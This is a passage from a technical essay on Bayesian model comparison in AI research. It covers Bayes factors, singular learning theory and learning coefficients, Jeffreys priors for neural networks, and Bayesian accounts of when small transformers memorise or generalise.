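Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States. The first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. A model in which the effect varied by state showed a much wider voting gap between rich and poor people in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the probability that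 any model was true.

When two models both seem plausible, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger one that contains both. Political scientists, for example, had debated whether voters choose the party closest to their own views or a more extreme party on their side, and Gelman suggested a model in which voters do some of each. This approach suits compute and reasoning training, since both can contribute to a gain and it would be useful to estimate how much each contributed. It works less well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a laboratory included a benchmark's questions in the training data, because a model halfway between the two answers describes nothing that could have happened.

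They also object to how strongly model comparisons depend on the parameter prior. The criticism is fair, and a sensitivity check reveals this dependence but doesn't remove it.

Model checks have their own weakness, which Jeffreys identified in his attack on p-values. Any detailed set of results is very improbable under any hypothesis, so improbability alone can't justify rejecting one. Researchers have to decide which features of the data to examine and how large a misfit matters. Gelman and Shalizi accept this and recommend looking for errors that would invalidate the particular conclusions a researcher wants to draw.

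The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew around 1900 that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Jeffreys would have agreed that the discrepancies deserved attention, but he would have kept using Newton's law in the meantime. *The Hypothesis-Testing Philosophy of Harold Jeffreys Expressed As a 13-Word Slogan* defends him by arguing that his tests only need the null hypothesis to predict better than the alternative, not to be true.

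That defence works if "better" means better in the ways the researcher cares about, and it may not. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, worries that the Kullback–Leibler divergence seems to depend on every property of the data, while a researcher often cares about only a few. Suppose one account of AI progress forecasts scores correctly on average but assumes half their real standard deviation. A rival has the right standard deviation, but its forecasts are one standard deviation too high. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first account's divergence from the truth is 0.81 log units per observation and the second's is only 0.5, so enough data will favour the account whose forecasts are too high. Navarro still finds Bayes factors useful when she understands the models and trusts the prior and the approximations.

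### Prediction scores and model weights

Several other methods start from the same two accounts and the same 510 solved questions but answer different questions.

| Method | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability, from even prior odds | If one of the two accounts is true, how probable is the reasoning account? | 99.97% |
| Bagging | What does that probability average over resampled versions of the data? | about 73% |
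| Held-out prediction | Which account would forecast new questions better? | reasoning, by 8.1 log units, with a standard error of 12.8 |
| Weights chosen for prediction | Which mixture of the two forecasts works best? | 55% reasoning, 45% compute |

The held-out score of 8.1 is the logarithm of 3,325, because neither account has a parameter to fit and each therefore gives a question the same probability whether or not the analyst has held it out. Read as a logarithm of odds, 8.1 is decisive. But it can also be read as an estimate of how much better one account forecasts, which doesn't require either account to be true. That estimate is smaller than its own standard error, so the lead could easily reverse on the next 1,000 questions.

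When hypotheses have parameters, held-out prediction also depends less on the parameter prior than a Bayes factor does. But it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same forecasts. For example, a comparison of growth curves can show which curve best predicts later data without showing what caused the growth.

Bagging addresses the instability that Yang and Zhu described. Huggins (2020), in *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, draws many new data sets at random from the original one, calculates the models' probabilities for each and averages them. A result that depends on a surplus of twenty solved questions often reverses in the resampled data, so averaging makes the probabilities less extreme, but it doesn't reveal that both accounts are wrong.

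A weighted combination of explanations can forecast well even when none of them is true. Standard Bayesian averaging uses the posterior probabilities as weights, so it would put almost all the weight on the reasoning account and predict a success rate of 59.99 per cent. Weights of 55 and 45 per cent would predict 51 per cent, which is close to the true rate. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* instead weights each model by how close it comes to a very flexible reference model, which tends to spread the weight more widely. None of these weights is the probability that an explanation is correct, and the account given 55 per cent here is certainly false.

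## Why the usual priors and approximations fail for neural networks

Most of the hypotheses so far had only one or two unknown quantities, such as a win rate or the size of an effect. A neural network can have billions, because its unknowns are its weights, the numbers that training sets. An engineer might want a network's marginal likelihood to judge which of several designs, or architectures, will predict best. An analyst might want it to work out what a trained network is doing, for example whether it has stored its answers or learned a general procedure. The standard formulas cause problems for both uses, though not always the same ones.

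### Parameter count and complexity

BIC penalizes each parameter by half the logarithm of the sample size because its derivation assumes that enough data will determine every parameter. Data often can't do this in a neural network. For example, a network with two weights might turn an input $x$ into $a\tanh(bx)$, where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve through zero. If the correct output is always zero, the network is right whenever either weight is zero, whatever the other one is. The best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point, and more data will never narrow the likelihood along those lines.

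Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how sharply the predictions change as the parameters change. All other models are singular, including neural networks and mixtures of bell curves. Where the parameters can shift along a line without changing the predictions, the determinant of the matrix is zero. The derivation of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) fails there because it takes the logarithm of that determinant, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

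A better measure of complexity is how much of the parameter prior lies close to the best settings. Let $K(w)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a network with weights $w$ from the true distribution. The prior probability of the settings with $K(w)$ below some small $\epsilon$ behaves like

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is its multiplicity. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. For the two-weight network, $K$ behaves like $a^2b^2$. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works out this case for weights between −1 and 1, and finds $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. A regular model with two parameters would have $\lambda=1$. If $\epsilon$ is one millionth, the condition $a^2b^2\le\epsilon$ holds on about 0.8 per cent of the square of possible weights, while the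 regular condition $a^2+b^2\le\epsilon$ holds on only 0.00008 per cent.

With $n$ observations, the data can rule out a setting only if its $K$ is larger than about $1/n$. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the best fit multiplied by $V(1/n)$, which gives Watanabe's formula:

$$\ln P(D\mid H)\approx \ln P(D\mid w_0,H)-\lambda\ln n+(m-1)\ln\ln n.$$

Here $w_0$ is a setting that comes as close to the truth as the model can. If the prior is positive everywhere, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$, and for regular models the formula reduces to BIC.

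The difference can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a network has a million weights and a learning coefficient of 5,000, and there are a billion observations. BIC subtracts $500{,}000\times20.7$, or about 10.4 million log units, while Watanabe's formula subtracts about 104,000. Suppose also that a rival with no adjustable quantities predicts worse than the network by an average of 0.001 log units per observation, or a million in total. BIC would favour the rival by 9.4 million log units, while Watanabe's formula would favour the network by about 900,000.

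The right penalty also depends on the distribution that generated the data. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, simulated data and fitted a mixture of two bell curves with three unknowns (the two centres and the share of the data in each curve). The log marginal likelihood fell by 1.49 per unit of $\ln n$ when the data came from two curves, close to BIC's 1.5, but by only 0.81 when the data came from one, close to the 0.75 that singular theory predicts.

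Those coefficients matter when an analyst asks whether data contain one group or two. A single curve with an unknown centre has a coefficient of 0.5. If one curve is the truth, BIC's penalties favour it by a factor of about $n$, while the correct penalties do so only by about $n^{1/4}$. With 10,000 observations, those factors are 10,000 and 10, apart from constants and small differences in fit.

This failure can distort the odds on explanations even when no neural network is involved. A growth line with a bend has two more unknowns than a straight line, namely the bend's size and date. If the bend has size zero, every date fits equally well, so the model is singular exactly when the straight line is true. With 100 independent measurements and a date that must fall well inside the record, BIC overstates the case for the straight line by a factor of about 10. *Differentiable Causal Discovery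 for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) compares two diagrams of cause and effect at a singular setting and finds that BIC favours the one with fewer arrows, while a criterion based on Watanabe's theory leaves them almost tied.

The number of weights in an AI model doesn't matter, however, if the hypotheses are only about its scores. The hypothesis that reasoning training doubled the rate of progress has the same few unknowns whether the models have a million weights or a trillion.

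### Estimating the learning coefficient

The formula seems circular because the learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, which the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer point out that one can't estimate the true distribution and use its coefficient, because the coefficient can jump when the distribution changes slightly. They instead average over the coefficients that the candidate models imply. Watanabe averages the fit over a flattened posterior distribution, in which each observation counts for only $1/\ln n$ of its usual weight. This approximates the marginal likelihood without knowing the true distribution.

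One condition of Watanabe's proof can fail if the model is singular and doesn't contain the true distribution. This is normally the case for language models, since no setting of their weights reproduces the exact distribution of human text.

Nobody can average over all the weight settings of a large network, so researchers estimate a local version of the learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced. They start from the trained weights and take thousands of small random steps, biased towards settings that fit the data and towards the starting point. The fit soon gets worse if most directions affect the predictions, and hardly changes if few do. The estimate is the average drop in fit per observation multiplied by $n\beta$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler favours a good fit.

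Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five such samplers on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose exact coefficients are known. On networks with up to about 100 million parameters, every sampler could get the right answer on average at some step size. But the plainest one was accurate only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. The samplers that adapt their steps to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by coefficient more accurately.

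These tests are encouraging, but most real networks have no exact answer to check against. When Hitchcock and Hoogland moved to a small language model, they could judge only whether the estimates were stable. One adaptive sampler failed visibly when its steps were too large, but the plain one could return a wrong number that looked plausible. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampler, describes choosing settings by checking that the runs look stable, and leaves the robustness of that procedure to future work.

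The estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports estimates for one trained network in which only these settings varied. The estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of the strength of the pull back to the starting point, so two estimates are comparable only if they were made with the same settings.

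Researchers have applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that the standard sampler, under standard settings, moved each weight of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B by several times the weight's typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the sampler had left the neighbourhood it was supposed to measure. When the pull back towards the original weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

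Ji and colleagues therefore calculated the estimate from the curvature near the trained weights, separately for each of the model's 144 components. In theory, the estimate should settle at the learning coefficient as $\beta$ grows, but it kept rising, roughly fifteenfold for a hundredfold increase in $\beta$. The curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, so the number of "important" directions depends on the chosen cutoff.

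The estimates still carry some information about the relative importance of components. Ji and colleagues measured each component's importance by how far the predictions changed when they switched it off. On a task of closing nested brackets, the rank correlation between this importance and another version of the estimate was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For brackets in ordinary text, it was only 0.16.

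A Bayes factor requires a much more precise estimate of $\lambda$ than a ranking does. With a billion observations, each unit of $\lambda$ adds 20.7 log units to the penalty. In the invented case with $\lambda=5{,}000$, a 1 per cent error would shift the result by about 1,000 log units, when 4.6 count as decisive. Getting the penalty right to within 4.6 would require knowing $\lambda$ to within 0.22, and nothing in these tests suggests that anyone can. A rough estimate is enough only when the gap is very large. For example, the network would still beat the rival with no adjustable quantities even if the true coefficient were five times the estimate.

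### Jeffreys's invariant prior

The leading penalty in Watanabe's formula doesn't depend on the parameter prior as long as that prior is positive at the best settings. Jeffreys's general rule for choosing parameter priors violates this condition in neural networks.

The rule solves a real problem. A flat prior on a growth rate is not flat on the doubling time, although the two describe the same thing, so "flat" depends on an arbitrary choice. Jeffreys proposed a prior density proportional to

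$$\sqrt{\det I(\theta)},$$

where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix. As *An objective prior that unifies objective Bayes and information-based inference* (2015) explains, he wanted a prior that stays the same however one labels the parameters. It gives more weight to regions where a small change in the parameter makes a noticeable difference to the data.

The rule works well for a simple quantity such as a win rate, where it gives the prior $1/\bigl(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}\bigr)$. This is somewhat lower than a flat prior near one half and higher near 0 and 1. In the earlier test with 5,100 wins in 10,000 pairs, using this prior instead of a flat one raises the Bayes factor for "no memorisation" from 11 to 17.

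In a network, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero wherever a smaller network could compute the same function. For the two-weight network with small weights, the prior density is proportional to $|a||b|^3$, which vanishes on both lines where the output is always zero, $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. Jeffreys's rule thus gives the lowest prior density to the parameter values that compute the simplest function, which is almost the reverse of his simplicity postulate.

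Watanabe's *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* analyzes a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the outputs). If the network can represent the truth exactly, Jeffreys's prior gives $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which restores BIC's full penalty, because the prior removes the settings that would have lowered it.

For a positive prior, Watanabe also gives an upper limit on the coefficient. Take a network with 10 inputs, one output and 100 hidden units, and suppose that 5 hidden units would be enough to represent the truth. The network has 1,200 parameters, so Jeffreys's prior gives a coefficient of 600. Under a positive prior it is at most

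$$\tfrac12\,(5\times12+95\times1)=77.5.$$

With 10,000 observations, Jeffreys's prior favours a network with 5 hidden units over the one with 100 by about 5,250 log units. A positive prior also favours the smaller network, but by at most about 440 log units.

Watanabe concludes that Jeffreys's prior is useful for finding the true model but not for predicting new data. The average prediction error is about $\lambda/n$, so in this example it would be 0.06 log units per observation with Jeffreys's prior and less than 0.008 with a positive prior. The stronger penalty under Jeffreys's prior helps to identify the smaller network, but this argument assumes that the true function is exactly one of the candidates, which is rarely safe to assume outside a simulation.

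This failure matters to an analyst only when a hypothesis is itself a singular model. Even then, Jeffreys's method doesn't require the rule. His own test for an unknown effect gave the effect a Cauchy prior instead.

### A prior on weights and a prior on functions

Engineers usually start training from random weights, often drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the same curve is a common choice of prior for a network's parameters. A hypothesis about what a network does concerns the function it computes, and this prior gives different functions very unequal probabilities, even though it looks like a statement of ignorance.

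In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured these probabilities in a case small enough to analyse. Their networks took seven inputs, each either 0 or 1, and gave a yes-or-no answer. This allows 128 input combinations and $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million random sets of weights for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded which function each set computed. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 answers.

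The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a function picked uniformly at random would almost certainly look like noise. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the network's bias toward simple functions was strong enough to cancel this growth, and the total probability was nearly the same at each level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the bias was weaker. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones so heavily that they made up most of the draws.

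The scale of the starting weights also affected what the networks learned. Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one chosen uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the rest. Networks that started at scale 1 did much better than those at scale 8 on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex ones.

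These networks used the tanh curve in each unit. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the preference for simple functions hardly varied with the scale of the weights. A bell curve over weights is therefore not a complete prior for a hypothesis about behaviour, because the behaviour it implies also depends on the rest of the network. Two analysts asking whether a network has learned a rule or stored a table could both assume "random weights" and still start from very different odds if one has scale 1 in mind and the other scale 8.

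### Does training sample from the posterior?

Suppose we draw a network's weights at random and keep only the draws that fit the training examples. The relative odds of the remaining functions do not change. For example, if random weights compute a certain rule with probability $10^{-6}$ and a certain table with probability $10^{-12}$, and both fit all the training examples, the posterior odds are still a million to one in favour of the rule.

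Those would be the network's odds if training worked this way. Real training uses gradient descent, which starts from one random setting and adjusts it step by step to reduce the errors. Mingard and colleagues argue that the two procedures agree "to first order". They cite an earlier comparison across many data sets and architectures, and they also found a close match in their seven-input networks. To predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, they multiplied the measured prior by an approximate likelihood. The predictions captured the main trends at both weight scales.

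This is more than a coincidence, because trained networks became more complex when the change of scale made the prior more complex. But the experiment drew the starting weights from the same distribution that defines the prior. The prior may therefore have influenced the results through the starting weights, even if training did not weight the functions according to Bayes's rule.

In Bayesian learning, the posterior gradually concentrates on the best-fitting settings with the smallest local learning coefficient. Watanabe's theorem doesn't show that gradient descent also ends up there, and Levine lists that question as open. Levine also mentions Khan and Rue's derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update, which makes some resemblance between the two less surprising. But even in a one-dimensional version of the coin game, nobody can yet calculate how often a network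 with only two hidden units will learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin".

Mingard and colleagues try to explain only why large networks generalise at all, and they treat the smaller differences between training methods as a separate question. But an analyst may need to account for those differences. An approximation that matches, to first order, the functions that training usually finds could still be far off for a behaviour that appears in one run out of a thousand.

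With small networks, the analyst can avoid the dispute over whether training follows the posterior by training the network many times and counting the outcomes. That isn't practical for a model that costs many millions of dollars to train once. For such a model, the prior odds on explanations of its behaviour depend directly on who is right, though the dispute has no bearing on why the industry's scores have risen.

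### Marginal likelihood and generalisation

Even an exactly calculated marginal likelihood can mislead an engineer. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas the engineer wants to know how well the model will predict after learning from those data.

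The difference comes from the early forecasts. In an invented example, architecture A has a very vague prior and loses 8 log units on each of the first ten observations, then learns quickly and loses only 0.50 on each later one. Architecture B loses 0.54 on every observation. After 1,000 observations, A has lost 575 and B 540, so the Bayes factor favours B by 35 log units, far beyond Jeffreys's threshold for decisive evidence. Yet A has predicted better since the eleventh observation and will probably predict the next one better too. The Bayes factor would favour A only after 1,875 observations.

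Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first $m-1$ forecasts:

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\ln P(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},H).$$

Leaving out the first ten forecasts puts A ahead by about 40 log units. The idea resembles Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factors. It requires choosing a cut-off $m$, and an engineer who tries enough designs can still overfit the remaining forecasts.

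Lotfi and colleagues found that the ordinary marginal likelihood could be negatively correlated with how well trained architectures predicted new data, while the conditional version was positively correlated over a range of data sizes. They also showed that the built-in Occam's razor doesn't prevent overfitting when someone tunes the prior itself. They used a small network to set the average curve in a flexible statistical model's prior, then adjusted that network to maximise the marginal likelihood. This in effect put the training data into the prior, and the model matched its training points but made confident, poor predictions elsewhere.

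Immer, Bauer and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021). They compared around 40 networks of different widths and depths on each of several image-recognition tasks. Networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on new images, and among networks of similar accuracy, the smaller ones tended to have higher estimates. Across a range of tests, the method did as well as or better than choosing settings by how well they predicted held-out data, and it used only the training data.

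The estimate came from Laplace's method, which fits a single bell-shaped peak around the trained weights, with further approximations to make the calculation feasible. Lotfi and colleagues criticise this method with a small example in which observations scatter around $\sin(w)$ and $w$ can lie anywhere from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$. Widening the range adds more peaks that fit equally well, so the true marginal likelihood hardly changes. Laplace's method counts only one peak. With $\alpha=10\pi$ there are typically twenty, so its answer is twenty times too low. Networks have far more equivalent peaks, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. A single layer of 40 units can be arranged in about $8\times10^{47}$ ways.

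A poor estimate of the marginal likelihood can still predict accuracy well. Immer and colleagues adjusted the width of the prior during training to raise the estimate, which probably removed much of the penalty for vague priors that caused the trouble with architecture A. Their estimate also describes the region around the trained weights, so it reflects the trained network as well as its prior. The two papers disagree about whether Laplace estimates are suitable for choosing architectures. But Lotfi and colleagues claim only that a higher marginal likelihood doesn't always mean better generalisation, and a good correlation in one collection of networks doesn't refute that. An engineer who can spare some data can more simply test each network on data it hasn't seen.

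An analyst comparing explanations has less reason to discard the early forecasts. Lotfi and colleagues themselves endorse the marginal likelihood for comparing fixed hypotheses, and cite general relativity's success in explaining Mercury's orbit. But if an explanation scored poorly on the early forecasts only because its parameter prior was carelessly wide, the score is weak evidence against it. The analyst should check whether a narrower prior would change the result.

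## Predicting which strategy a small transformer learns

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train many of them and check directly whether Bayes's rule predicts the result. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this for the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The paper expresses the posterior odds between two strategies a transformer might learn using a Bayes factor and prior odds, much as Jeffreys did, and compares the result with the behaviour of several hundred trained networks.

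The behaviour was in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model shown three English words with made-up translations can infer the rule and apply it to a fourth.

### Three tasks and two strategies

In the simplest of the three tasks, an urn holds balls of eight or more types in unknown proportions. The transformer receives a sequence of random draws and must output the probability of each type for the next ball. Before training, the researchers made a fixed set of 4 to 4,096 urns with random proportions. Every training sequence came from one of these urns.

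A transformer could memorise the proportions in each urn, use Bayes's rule to work out how probable it is that each urn produced the current sequence, and average the urns' proportions weighted by those probabilities. Or it could generalise by treating all possible proportions as equally probable beforehand. This gives a version of Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each type. If there are eight types and 3 of the first 8 balls were red, the next is red with probability (3 + 1)/(8 + 8), or 1/4. Both strategies are Bayesian, but memorising uses a prior over a list of known urns, while generalising uses a smooth prior over all possible urns.

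The second task is linear regression. Each example pairs several input numbers with an output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise, and the transformer must predict the output for new inputs. It can memorise by storing the sets of weights that occurred in training, or generalise by estimating the weights afresh from the examples with ridge regression, a standard method that pulls estimates slightly towards zero.

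In the third task, classification, the transformer sees a list of noisy items, each labelled 0 or 1, and then another noisy copy of one of them without a label. A memorising transformer ignores the list and recalls the label from training, while a generalising one finds the most similar item in the list and copies its label.

Memorising almost always gives better predictions on the training data, so it is puzzling that transformers ever generalise. Earlier studies had found that transformers trained on many different tasks tend to end up generalising. With a moderate number of tasks, they often generalise at first and then switch to memorising as training continues, an effect known as transience. Wurgaft and colleagues found both patterns in all three of their tasks. They scored each network from 0, if its predictions matched the generalising strategy, to 1, if they matched the memorising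 one.

### The posterior odds during training

Let $M$ be the memorising strategy, $G$ the generalising one, and $D$ the training data after $N$ steps. The log posterior odds are

$$\eta=\ln\frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid G)}+\ln\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}.$$

The first term is the log Bayes factor. Neither strategy has free parameters, so there is no parameter prior to average over and no Occam factor. If $L_M$ and $L_G$ are the strategies' average losses per step on the training data, in log units, an ideal learner's log Bayes factor would be $N(L_G-L_M)$, or $N\,\Delta L$.

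Networks learn less from each example than an ideal learner would. Their excess loss usually falls as a power law, and is about $A/n^{\alpha}$ at step $n$. Summed over $N$ steps, this excess is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which Wurgaft and colleagues use as the effective amount of data. The log Bayes factor becomes $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\Delta L$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times as much evidence.

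The derivation converts the total into a number of examples by dividing it by a strategy's average loss, then treats the result as the same for both strategies. If we divided by each strategy's own loss, the two log probabilities would be equal and the Bayes factor would always be 1. The power of $N$ is therefore better seen as a plausible assumption than as a consequence of Bayes's rule.

The prior odds come from a description-length prior. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each strategy as a short program, added any data it needed, such as the table of urns, and compressed the bundle with four standard tools. The smallest result, $K$ bits, served as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. They set the prior proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$, where the exponent $\beta$ allows for the difference between a short program and one that a transformer can easily implement. The complete formula is

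$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Converting $\eta$ to a probability gives the weight on memorising, and the formula predicts that the network's output will blend the two strategies in those proportions.

An invented example shows how a switch can happen. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, $\gamma$ is 1, and memorising lowers the loss by 0.5. The generalising program takes 10,000 bits, and the memorising one takes 40,000 because it includes a table of tasks. The complexity term is then $0.693\times(200-100) = 69.3$, and it stays the same throughout training.

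| Training steps | Loss term | Complexity term | Log odds on memorising | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 69.3 | −53.5 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 69.3 | −19.3 | practically 0 |
| 19,200 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 0 | 50% |
| 21,000 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 40,000 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 30.7 | practically 100% |

The odds favour generalising for about the first 19,200 steps because it is simpler, then favour memorising once the evidence for it outweighs the penalty for its complexity. With more tasks, the memorising program needs a longer table, and its advantage in loss shrinks because a long list of urns resembles the smooth distribution they were drawn from. If the program grew to 90,000 bits and its advantage fell to 0.25, the switch would come 16 times later, after about 307,000 steps. A researcher who stopped training at 100,000 steps would conclude that the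 network had settled on generalising.

The timing of the predicted switch depends heavily on both exponents. With $\beta=1$, the ordinary description-length prior, the switch in the first example would come after 1.7 billion steps. With $\alpha=0$, so that every step counts in full, it would come after only 139. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same two errors when they removed the exponents from their own fits.

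The formula is also relevant to a dispute about whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference. Raventós and colleagues, who introduced the regression experiment in 2023, called the generalising solution non-Bayesian because it isn't the best strategy for the tasks in the training set. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether it is Bayesian depends on the assumed prior. A learner whose prior favours simple strategies strongly enough should generalise for a while, even though memorising fits the training data better.

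### How well the formula fits

For each combination of task and network design, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks, one for each size of training set, and recorded their behaviour throughout training. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately to each of the 72 resulting maps, using 80 per cent of the points and keeping the rest for testing. In linear regression, the formula's predictions matched the transformers' outputs with an average $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The average rank correlation for the urns was also 0.97, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92. An earlier method that fitted the blend separately at every point would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

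Part of this success comes from knowing the two strategies. Over much of each map, one of them alone describes the network well, so even a rough rule for blending them would score highly. Comparing the predicted weight on memorising with the networks' positions on the 0-to-1 scale tests the odds more directly. The correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three tasks.

But many formulas could produce a smooth boundary in about the right place, and the reported comparisons are with versions of the same formula that lack one of its parameters. Comparing it with an ordinary logistic curve in the logarithms of training time and task number, which would also have three parameters, would show how much the loss and complexity terms contribute. The test points also came from the same training runs as the fitted ones, so they are a weaker check than new runs would be.

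The researchers also made two choices by hand. They left out the earliest part of training, when the network resembles neither strategy, and chose the cut-off by a rule of thumb. They also multiplied the length of the generalising program by 5 in three of the classification maps, where the compressed programs were about the same length but the networks clearly tended to memorise when there were few tasks. Their explanation is that copying a label from the list is harder for a transformer than the length of the code suggests. That may be right, but the complexity measure still failed in those maps, and the researchers used the networks' behaviour to correct it.

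The exponent $\beta$ raises a similar problem. It fell as the researchers widened the networks' layers, which fits the observation that wider networks memorise more. But they had estimated $\beta$ from that same behaviour, so the formula describes the effect of width rather than predicting it. In Jeffreys's scheme, researchers have to set the prior odds before they see the data.

### New predictions

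Beyond the fitted maps, the formula predicts that the move towards memorising should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, which it did. It also predicts that behaviour should change fastest near even odds, but the researchers checked this using S-shaped curves they had already fitted to the data, so the test could hardly have failed.

The most informative prediction concerns the time of the switch. Setting $\eta=0$ gives

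$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. In the urn task it did, and for smaller numbers of urns the predicted times were close to the observed ones. To test larger numbers, the researchers trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million. Both switched later than predicted.

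The formula predicts that a network will eventually memorise completely, but some networks levelled off partway in the main experiments, which kept the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) constant. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought the curves closer to the prediction, so the long urn experiments used that method. In linear regression, however, the method worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start of training and failed when it took 5,000, a difference the formula does not explain.

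### A similar formula from singular learning theory

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had already reached a similar trade-off from Watanabe's theory. They treated each strategy as a region of a single network's possible weights and compared the marginal likelihoods of the two regions. To leading order, the log posterior odds on memorising after $n$ observations are

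$$n\,(L_G-L_M)-(\lambda_M-\lambda_G)\ln n,$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 per observation but has a coefficient 50 higher. The odds then favour generalising until about 54,500 observations and memorising after that.

Here the penalty for complexity grows slowly with the data, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula it is fixed. The learning coefficient also measures a strategy's complexity as the network implements it, so this approach doesn't require an exponent to convert program length into difficulty for a transformer. However, researchers can estimate the coefficient only for networks they have trained, not for the two ideal strategies.

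Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on up to 32,768 regression tasks, each with a different set of regression weights. The networks ended up memorising when there were 128 or fewer tasks and generalising when there were 362 or more. Transience was clear between 16 and 128 tasks. The estimated coefficients broadly agreed with the theory. In the memorising networks, they rose with the number of tasks and passed those of the generalising networks at about the point where transience began. Above 32 tasks they unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because the networks had memorised only approximately.

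This supports the ordering of events, but Carroll and colleagues did not forecast numerically when a network would switch. They also present the Bayesian formula as an analogy, because they trained their networks with gradient descent and nobody has derived the corresponding rule for gradient descent.

### Rival accounts of the same curves

Both formulas give the network's odds between strategies, so a weight of 99 per cent on memorising doesn't make the Bayesian account of training 99 per cent probable. Several other accounts also predict that networks will generalise first and memorise later, so observing that switch gives a Bayes factor close to 1 between the accounts. The useful evidence comes from experiments where their predictions differ.

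One rival explanation of the switch is a race between the circuits, or groups of connected components, that a transformer uses to memorise and to generalise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced these circuits in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, which studied sequences where each symbol depends on the one before. In their account, the circuit that becomes useful first receives more of the training signal and holds the other back. Transformers trained on fewer than about 94 different sets of transition probabilities began by memorising, and those trained on more began by generalising.

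The researchers tested the race explanation by slowing the learning of the generalising circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold. This did not change the data, the network's design or the two strategies, so the loss difference and program lengths in the Bayesian formula also stayed the same. The formula therefore did not predict the shift, although someone could refit its constants afterwards. In a second experiment, the researchers told the network which set of probabilities had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. A simplicity account can explain that result more easily, because the extra information makes memorising simpler.

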